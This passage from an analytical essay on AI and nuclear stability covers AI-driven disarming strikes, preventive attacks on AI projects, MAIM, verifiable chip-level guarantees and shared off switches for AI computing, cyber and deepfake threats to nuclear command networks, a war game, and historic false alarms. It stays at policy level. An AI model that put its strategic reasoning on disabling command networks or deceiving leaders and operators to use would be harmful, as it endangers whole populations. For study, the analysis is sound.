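Pimpale argues that an attacker must do six things at once to escape retaliation. It must keep the victim from launching on warning; destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos; shoot down any missiles that survive; and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been money, not physics. AI that did most of the design work and paperwork would cut the AI leader's costs while its rival's stayed the same, so the leader could afford several huge projects at once.

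A general lead is worrying because it helps with every requirement. If an attacker had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the six, its chance of meeting all six would be 26 per cent. If better AI raised each chance to 95 per cent, the chance of meeting all six would be 74 per cent, although no single improvement would be dramatic.

Pimpale suggests that very accurate missiles could carry low-yield warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that governments do start wars that kill that many. This probably underrates the taboo against using nuclear weapons, since no government has used even a small one in war since 1945.

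Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a similar worry in *Against racing to AGI* and add that autonomous weapons could attack a rival's command posts. But they doubt that the winner of a race to AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.

### How quickly AI becomes weapons

AI is improving very fast. Researchers at METR, a group that tests AI systems, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

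AI also speeds up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. It is weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

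Pimpale's argument also depends on AI getting better at engineering. Pimpale expects most intellectual fields to follow the same trend, but the evidence for that is thinner. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Satellite design probably falls between these cases, since simulations can check much of the engineering but not whether the whole system would work in a war.

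The tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve, because savings outside production would not be enough. Pimpale's two examples, the commercial rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on producing what they sell. If AI made everything except production free, their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

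Pimpale answers that components are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing. But someone still has to do the physical tests, so a threefold fall in price looks better supported than a tenfold one. That would cut the price of a $10 million interceptor to about $3.3 million, still far more than the $1 million missile it has to stop.

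Armed forces then have to learn to use what engineers design. Perry World House argues that military advantage comes less from invention than from fitting a new capability into training, doctrine and routine, which takes years. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Carrying out even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm takes factories, exercises and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

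However, slow absorption doesn't by itself shrink a lead. Suppose the leader reaches some level of AI in 2030 and its rival reaches it in 2031, and both take six years to turn it into working forces. The leader's forces are ready in 2036 and the rival's in 2037, so the gap is still a year. But the rival gains warning, because it can watch the leader launch satellites for years and use that time to build decoys, which need no advanced AI. The rival could even be ready first if the leader's military were slower to change. If the leader took eight years and the rival took five, the rival's forces would be ready in 2036 and the leader's in 2038.

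The lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot yet keep out the best state hackers, so a country that has fallen behind could steal the leader's model. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs. If dominance requires being many steps ahead, a few thefts might prevent it. Paul Bracken expects AI to make mobile targets much easier to destroy, but he still thinks no technological advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better (Bracken, 2026, *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*).

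### Restoring a deterrent on a smaller budget

Pimpale doubts that a country far behind in AI could make up for the gap by building more silos, submarines and launchers. These would help for a while, but each might cost more than the missiles or interceptors the leader would need to defeat it.

This depends on what the country buys. As before, suppose an attacker needs five warheads to be sure of destroying one moving launcher or one convincing decoy. If delivering a warhead costs $10 million now, AI might cut that to $1 million. Attacking the decoy would then cost $5 million instead of $50 million, but a $2 million decoy would still be worth buying. (These prices are invented.) The decoy stops being worthwhile if the leader's sensors can recognise it, so deception matters more than the price of missiles.

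Fearon gives a longer list of countermeasures. A government could keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of foreign submarine hunters. It could also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or even inside the rival's country, since smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past border controls. Fearon also cites North Korea, which the United States has been unable to force to give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population.

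Fearon is probably right that a determined nuclear state could keep some ability to retaliate. But a bomb hidden in a foreign port would be very hard to guard against theft or unauthorised use, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter. Cheap ways of preserving deterrence may therefore weaken crisis stability.

### The temptation to attack early

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, describes a preventive attack as an attempt to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. Such an attack on an AI programme could involve missile strikes on data centres, chip factories or power stations, but also hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers.

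A government that has fallen behind could make a rough calculation of whether to attack its rival's AI projects. On the earlier scale, where complete destruction is −100, suppose that domination by the rival is −80. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will gain the power to disarm the government and use it, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *e* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Attacking removes an expected loss of 80*qs* and adds one of 100*e*. If *e* is 10 per cent, attacking looks better once *q* exceeds 25 per cent when *s* is 50 per cent, or 50 per cent when *s* is only 25 per cent.

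All three numbers are guesses, so Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. RAND exercises in which participants played US officials provide a little evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI (2025) notes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely, although keeping them uninformed is hardly a good policy.

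In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state with AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI is to attack to prevent one. That fits the calculation, because a state with better weapons and better hackers could expect a higher *s*. A country that is behind also has options other than attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to steal the results of American companies' expensive research and put them to use faster.

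Pimpale expects governments that fear for their nuclear deterrents to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and target each other's satellites and chip industries. Several of these steps would raise the chance of an accidental war before any country could disarm a rival, and even if none ever could.

### Racing

The obvious response is to try to get AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for this as a game between two states. They then adjust the payoffs to reflect dangers they think the case leaves out, such as losing control of the AI, and their doubts that getting AGI first would make a state dominant.

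| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the case for racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. After the adjustment, it gains nothing by racing alone, but racing is still better if the rival races, because the state gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A government that is unsure of its rival would therefore still lean towards racing. The argument against racing also needs the claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that racing causes the rival to race. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but if the numbers are taken literally, restraint is better only if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, say from 90 per cent to below 60.

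They believe restraint could have that much influence, partly because they saw no real race in July 2025. Governments were investing fairly little and researchers still moved between countries. That evidence is now more than a year old.

A race gives the losing state more reason to attack, since it raises that state's estimate of *q*. Sarah Kreps sees some advantage in speed, because she thinks the dangerous period is when nobody knows who is ahead, and a faster, more open race would shorten it. But racing also encourages secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If a company does this with an evaluator it invited in, a foreign government will have to guess how capable its rival's AI is.

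### Hardening forces and AI projects

A government can instead prepare to survive a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States, whoever gets AGI first. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and other RAND researchers (2026) similarly suggest that the US military use AI to deceive adversaries, resist hacking and field large numbers of weapons.

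Protecting nuclear forces does the most to reduce the risk of preventive war, because it lowers *q* directly. The leader benefits too, since a rival that feels secure has less reason to bomb the leader's data centres, so the leader should perhaps welcome a rival's quieter submarines.

Protecting data centres and laboratories lowers *s*, the chance that an attack would work, but it is expensive. Mueller points out that the defender has to pay in advance to protect many targets, while the attacker can pick whichever one is still weak. Strict security may also slow the research it protects.

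### Threatening to disrupt AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would not try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because they would expect rivals to disable the project. Those rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The proposal also includes limits on the spread of advanced chips and measures to keep the United States competitive.

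Game theory gives this logic some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game in which each side chooses once, and finds that both choose sabotage. Adding shared dangers to the model, such as losing control of the AI, can make cooperation possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves study because it might buy time, but they foresee several problems. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let a state train powerful AI without a huge data centre, so there will be fewer large targets to attack. As companies improve their security, sabotage and hacking may stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model there.

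MAIM also lacks a clear line that both sides can see. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM they threaten to retaliate for research progress, which is continuous and hard for outsiders to measure. A state that means the threat has to be ready at all times to carry out a preventive attack. If sabotage works and stays secret, MAIM could lower the risk of war by removing the lead that a rival fears. If only bombing would work, MAIM makes preventive war official policy. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

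### Assurances that a rival can check

A leader could also promise not to use its AI to undermine its rival's deterrent. The rival would want proof, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the means to provide it into AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, without revealing everything about the work. A stricter version would prevent the chip from running forbidden tasks.

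They describe two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model, sharing access to the best models, or giving each side a way to switch off much of the other's AI computing. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep its lead but forbids it to develop technology that would defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

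The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but its rival has good reason to refuse one. Inspectors can look for a known technology such as missile defence, but nobody can list the weapons that future AI will invent, so checking for them would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. By the time such a weapon appeared, the rival would also be much poorer and weaker than the leader, and so poorly placed to renegotiate. It therefore has an incentive to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has leverage. Even that guarantee would need regular revision, because a cap on computing power would not stop algorithms from improving.

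Inspectors could also miss cheating. If they take apart one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. Inspections are therefore more likely to detect the secret training of a powerful model, which would take a large number of doctored chips, than the smuggling of a finished model out of the system, which might take only one.

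Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that benefits only its rival. But the leader would also benefit if its rival might otherwise attack its data centres. A believable guarantee would lower *q*, and a shared off switch would give a worried government an option to try before firing missiles. Aarne and Petrie call such a veto a less explosive variant of MAIM, though they describe their ideas as speculative. An international body would also have to oversee the design and production of the chips.

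A leader could offer its rival some reassurance without special chips by limiting the large, visible systems that a disarming strike would need, above all missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A limit on interceptors in orbit would leave a rival's surviving missiles able to reach their targets, and AI research could continue.

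## Protecting command networks and the information leaders receive

A missile that survives an attack helps deterrence only if a leader can still order its launch and the crew believes the order is genuine. Both depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An attacker could try to stop the launch order from reaching a hundred launchers instead of finding and destroying them. Cyber operations, which use software to spy on, alter or disable someone else's computers, might block the order without an explosion.

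### Why even a suspected intrusion is dangerous

To prevent accidental or unauthorised launches, governments let only a few people and posts order one. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, points out that an attacker therefore needs to disable only a few points. Advanced militaries now have so many kinds of warning sensors that hacking one achieves little. However, the data from all of them pass through a few large processing centres, and hacking one of those could do much more harm.

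Schneider thinks that shutting down such a centre would be hard, and that backup power and manual procedures would probably restore it soon. She worries more about false data. Operators often don't understand how the software reaches its results, so if they find some false data, they may stop trusting the rest, including a true warning.

An intruder who has done no damage can still cause alarm, because access that lets a rival read a network may also let it disable the network later. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack. A rival preparing to attack would have broken into the government's NC3 with probability 0.9, and a rival with no such plan would have done so to spy with probability 0.3. Discovering an intruder then raises the estimated chance of attack to about 6 per cent. That is well below the 20 per cent threshold at which striking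 first became the better choice for a state with vulnerable forces in the first-strike game. But the intrusion may also make leaders doubt that a launch order would get through later, which could lead them to give the order sooner or allow commanders to launch without one.

### What players did with a cyber weapon

There is no public record of how leaders behave when they learn of a vulnerability in their own or a rival's NC3. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) therefore used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, held at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised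 its nuclear forces.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop it launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their NC3, which is labelled a "vulnerability" in the table.

| Group | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 1 | Used exploit, scenario 2 | Launched nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
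|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

No team launched nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

The vulnerable teams mostly held back, although many strategists had expected vulnerable states to strike first out of fear. In the group with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some of them doubted that their own weapons would work. However, many teams tried to compensate for the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating retaliation.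 One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications, even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

The exploit made teams bolder. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario described a counterforce campaign, 39 included a cyber attack on the neighbour's NC3, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players tended to trust the exploit and downplay the vulnerability, even though the researchers had described both in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainties.

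The first-strike game shows why trusting an exploit too much is dangerous. When both sides had survivable weapons, striking first meant a loss of 95, so it made sense only if the rival was at least 95 per cent likely to attack. Suppose a working exploit would cut that loss to 10. A government that believes the exploit has a 90 per cent chance of working expects to lose 18.5 by striking first, so it would strike once it thought an attack was about 19 per cent likely. If the exploit's true chance of working is only 50 per cent, the government should wait until an attack is 53 per cent likely.

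The percentages in the table are not forecasts. Each group averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 and 11 per cent represent about six and three teams, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Every launch came from a team with an exploit, and chance is a less likely explanation for that. If the exploit had made no difference, this would happen only about once in several hundred tries.

The players included students and experts, and only 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise. They faced no live opponent who could respond to their plans. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. The game is therefore a good test of how people respond to a cyber weapon they believe in, but it can't show how often real leaders would have one or how likely they would be to launch.

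### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Military networks use cryptography to hide messages and prove who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward their own move to newer standards by years, to the first half of 2027.

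The weaknesses do not affect these newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, and told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods. A cryptographer quoted by Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called such a warning from the NSA quite rare.

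The implications for nuclear networks are mostly unknown. NSA (2022) addresses networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence activities, which surely include NC3. But the companies did not mention nuclear networks, the NSA did not specify which systems were affected, and governments keep secret which cryptography their NC3 uses.

The post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret, so the weaknesses are presumably there. Launch orders need not depend on it, because officers can hand out secret codes in advance, so the discoveries do not imply that anyone can forge an order. The networks that connect nuclear forces to suppliers, maintenance crews, intelligence agencies and allies are more likely to use ordinary commercial cryptography. These networks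 may also be growing, since the United States began a programme in 2017 to spend over $77 billion on replacing old analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems.

Old messages are also at risk. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. An intercepted description of how a command network works could help an attacker for decades, long after any intercepted launch codes had expired.

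The discoveries could also worry America's rivals. Russian and Chinese planners now know that the US government has learned of weaknesses they may not have found themselves, and they cannot check whether it is using those weaknesses to read their messages. The announcement could therefore make them trust their own NC3 less, even if the United States has never accessed it.

### Deceiving leaders without touching NC3

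A leader also learns about a crisis from intelligence reports, news, social media and calls with allies. An attacker could put false information into any of these, and even a perfectly secure command network would then carry an order based on it. "You don't have to touch a system to attack it," one expert told the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on NTI's interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews record these experts' concerns, but they don't establish a consensus or test how likely each danger is.

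Several experts feared that false information could make a president retaliate for an attack that had not happened. It could also make the president disbelieve a real attack, or doubt that US forces were ready and loyal. The false information might be a deepfake (AI-generated audio or video) of a trusted adviser, or a pattern of false facts planted in several places at once.

Planting the same story in several places works because each report seems to confirm the others. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and a report of preparations is ten times as likely if the rival is preparing one as if it is not. One report should raise the leader's estimate to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent report should raise it to about 50 per cent. But an ally might, in good faith, pass on a report based on the same forged video that the leader's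 own intelligence service relied on. That second report adds no evidence, so the estimate should stay at about 9 per cent.

AI-written briefings could hide this mistake. One expert pointed out that a language model can produce a detailed, polished report instantly, and a president may assume from its quality that officials have checked it carefully.

An attacker could also target the people who operate nuclear forces. Their phones and online accounts leave data that foreign governments can buy or steal, and AI makes it cheaper to send thousands of people individually tailored messages meant to frighten, distract or blackmail them. Security checks look for staff who already have weaknesses, and are much less useful against a rival that creates new ones. One expert imagined a campaign, planned over years, that would cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. A country with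 a large arsenal could absorb a 10 per cent loss, but its leaders might not know whether the losses would stop there.

Deception may be more likely to cause paralysis than a mistaken launch. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect hacking. As forgeries become common, a leader may also doubt true reports, which weakens retaliation but makes a hasty launch less likely.

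### Defences and their costs

Keeping nuclear networks apart from the internet and from conventional forces closes many routes to attackers, but they can still get in through suppliers, software updates and insiders. The government also has to buy two sets of satellites, cables and computers, and its warning officers get less data. Schneider's network theory suggests that separation can make a deliberate attack more tempting, because the attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting. The table shows the main danger she expects from each design.

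| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |
| Separate | Deliberate nuclear use | No single one; the most resilient design, but the most expensive and least efficient |

These are hypotheses, and secrecy makes them hard to test. But they suggest that separating a government's networks while still running everything through one or two centres only replaces one danger with another.

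**Independent channels.** A government can send the same order by cable, radio and satellite. Cables over its own territory are the hardest to tamper with but reach only fixed places, while satellites reach almost everywhere but are easier to jam. If each of three channels has a 70 per cent chance of working after an attack, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. But if all three use the same encryption, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a rival has broken it, the chance that crews have a working channel they can trust falls to 88 per cent. Adding a fourth channel with the same encryption would raise that only to 89 per cent, whereas giving one of the three a different encryption that the rival has not broken would raise it to 95. Using different systems also means more equipment to maintain and defend, and more chances for crews to receive conflicting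 messages.

**Authentication.** Codes and digital signatures can show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Stricter checks make it harder for a false order to get through, but they also block more real ones. If a real order must pass four checks and each wrongly rejects one order in fifty, about 8 per cent of real orders fail on the first try. Adopting the new cryptographic standards also means changing equipment in silos, aircraft and submarines. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to be able to replace an algorithm quickly instead of relying on any one permanently. That is sensible after December's news, but an intruder might misuse the update system.

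Leaders can also check that a caller is who they claim to be, for instance by ringing an ally back on a known line before acting on the call. This takes minutes they may not have, and it cannot show whether the ally is mistaken. Some of NTI's experts suggested keeping cryptographic records of where an AI's training data came from. These would reveal later tampering, but not whether the data was accurate in the first place.

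**AI-aided network defence.** AI can monitor far more network traffic than people can. It can also compare readings from many sensors and discard those that do not fit. NTI's study suggests that adaptive AI may be the only way to keep up with AI-generated deception. One expert proposed creating online identities for fictitious missile officers, so that attempts to manipulate them would give early warning of a campaign against real officers. But a defensive tool needs wide access to the network, which makes it a valuable target, and it needs the same careful approval as any other AI near nuclear forces. It will also raise false alarms. If it checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will have ten suspected intrusions to investigate every day, each of which could look like the start of an attack during a crisis.

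**Rehearsed fallback.** Crews can practise working with paper codes, voice radio and manual controls, so that losing a computer network slows them down without stopping them. Schneider calls this graceful degradation. This fallback takes training time and requires keeping old equipment in service, and the slower pace is a serious drawback for a force that relies on launch on warning. Crews have to practise regularly because people forget how to do tasks they usually leave to software.

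Fallbacks and varied channels are probably the most worthwhile protections. They protect against weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and they make a rival less confident that its exploit would work. They also give leaders a better response to a suspected intrusion than handing over or automating the decision to launch, as many teams did in the war game.

### Staying out of a rival's command network

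A government that could disable a rival's NC3 might prevent some of the retaliation in a war, and could spy on the rival until then. The teams in the game found this hard to resist, but the advantage is less certain in practice than it was in the game. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how difficult it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly. An attacker can hardly test an exploit fully without risking discovery, and the rival may unknowingly fix the vulnerability at any time.

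Such an exploit also adds little to deterrence. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows about a vulnerability in its network will try to fix it. The exploit is useful mainly for fighting a nuclear war, and because it may soon stop working, its owner has a reason to use it early in a crisis. If the rival discovers it, the rival may put its forces on alert or let commanders launch on their own. When both states have secure second strikes, giving up such exploits weakens deterrence only slightly and makes a crisis safer.

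Schneider and colleagues point out that a government that refrains from intruding into its rival's networks has no reliable way to check that the rival is doing the same. That is a strong reason to invest in defence, but a weaker reason to intrude in return, since breaking into the rival's network does not fix the weaknesses in one's own. In the second scenario of the war game, teams' own vulnerability did little to stop them from attacking, so the threat of retaliation in kind may not protect NC3 either.

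Restraint would make intrusions much rarer, but it would also make each one far more alarming. In the earlier example, discovering an intruder raised the estimated chance of attack only from 2 to 6 per cent, because peaceful rivals also spied 30 per cent of the time. If a norm against such spying cut that rate to 3 per cent, the same discovery would raise the estimate to 38 per cent. A government that adopts restraint therefore has to make sure its own spies follow it, for example by requiring the leader's personal approval for any operation that might touch a rival's NC3.

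Even careful spies could break the rule by accident if a rival runs its nuclear and conventional forces on the same network. Separate networks make restraint easier, but they also give a less restrained attacker a clearer target.

The choice is hardest with a small nuclear power such as North Korea. Disabling its NC3 might save American or South Korean cities, because it has few weapons and few ways to command them. But Schneider thinks it would take little to make a state in that position strike first. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming, and they might read an intrusion into their NC3 as the start of one.

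## Judging attack warnings and gaining time to decide

A government can receive a false warning of nuclear attack without any hacking or deception. American, Soviet and Russian officers faced four well-known cases between 1979 and 1995. They recognised the error each time, but some later accounts make these cases sound closer to nuclear war than the evidence supports.

### Four false alarms

| Date | What went wrong | What exposed the error | How long it took |
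|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack from a software test appeared on live US screens | Satellites and radars detected no missiles | Under six minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed zeros to twos in messages giving the number of missiles | No sensor data; random numbers; command posts saw different figures | Minutes to disbelieve it, 33 to end the alert |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight probably reflected off high clouds into a Soviet satellite | The duty officer thought five missiles too few for a real attack | Uncertain |
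| 25 January 1995 | Notice of a research rocket did not reach Russian radar crews | The rocket was not heading for Russia | Minutes |

The US system handled doubtful signals in three stages. Duty officers at four command posts first discussed a signal by telephone. If it might be a threat, they called a threat assessment conference with senior officers. The president joined only at the third stage, the missile attack conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 3,703 routine first-stage calls in 18 months, or about seven a day. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Four signals reached the second stage, and none reached the third.

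In 1979, software that simulated an attack for a test passed into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that analyses warning data. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

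Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the false alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while working radars detected none. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown denied in his memo that any nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but his memo dates from the same month and is probably the better evidence. It does not settle everything, since according to the National Security Archive's summary of declassified records, NORAD concluded eight minutes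 after the warning appeared that an attack was under way.

The best-known story from these years is hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled being phoned at three in the morning and told of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200 in a second call. He believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. and the fault was producing numbers such as 200 and 2,020.

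In June 1980, NORAD was constantly sending the other command posts a message reporting zero missiles, to check that the lines were open, when a chip worth less than 50 cents began turning some of the zeros into twos. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported at 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers kept appearing. At one point a display falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the last alert ended at 2.58.

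Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine error. Podvig is less impressed, since officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though direct data from satellites and radars showed no attack. Human judgement prevented a launch but was slow to stop the precautions, and bomber crews started their engines again three days later, while NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the fault.

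In 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. When they reported five missile launches, he judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. In the popular version, given in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the rules called for retaliation and Petrov may have saved the world by not reporting the launches to his superiors. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have phoned Petrov for more information.

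Retaliation was also much less imminent than the popular story implies. Podvig told Russia Matters, for *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before retaliating. If that is right, a mistake by Petrov would probably not have led directly to a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore claims too confidently that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov still deserves credit for a sound decision under pressure, made without knowing what his superiors would do.

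The cause of the alarm is also an inference. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, a US missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. Soviet engineers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight, but near the equinox high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same bases from a very different angle.

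In 1995, US and Norwegian scientists studying the northern lights launched a rocket whose path resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Russian planners feared that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind its radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and one American author believes that his officers advised a launch. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, at a time when the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, thinks the system did activate the briefcase, though the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. The Atomic Heritage Foundation adds that Russian satellites were still watching US missile bases, so Yeltsin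 could probably see that no full-scale attack was under way.

### What AI could add

Missile warning already uses a simple kind of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain that current systems apply fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people to check. Machine learning would find its own patterns in the data. It might recognise a missile from a few seconds of heat where a fixed rule needs a minute, or learn which reflections occur at which time of year.

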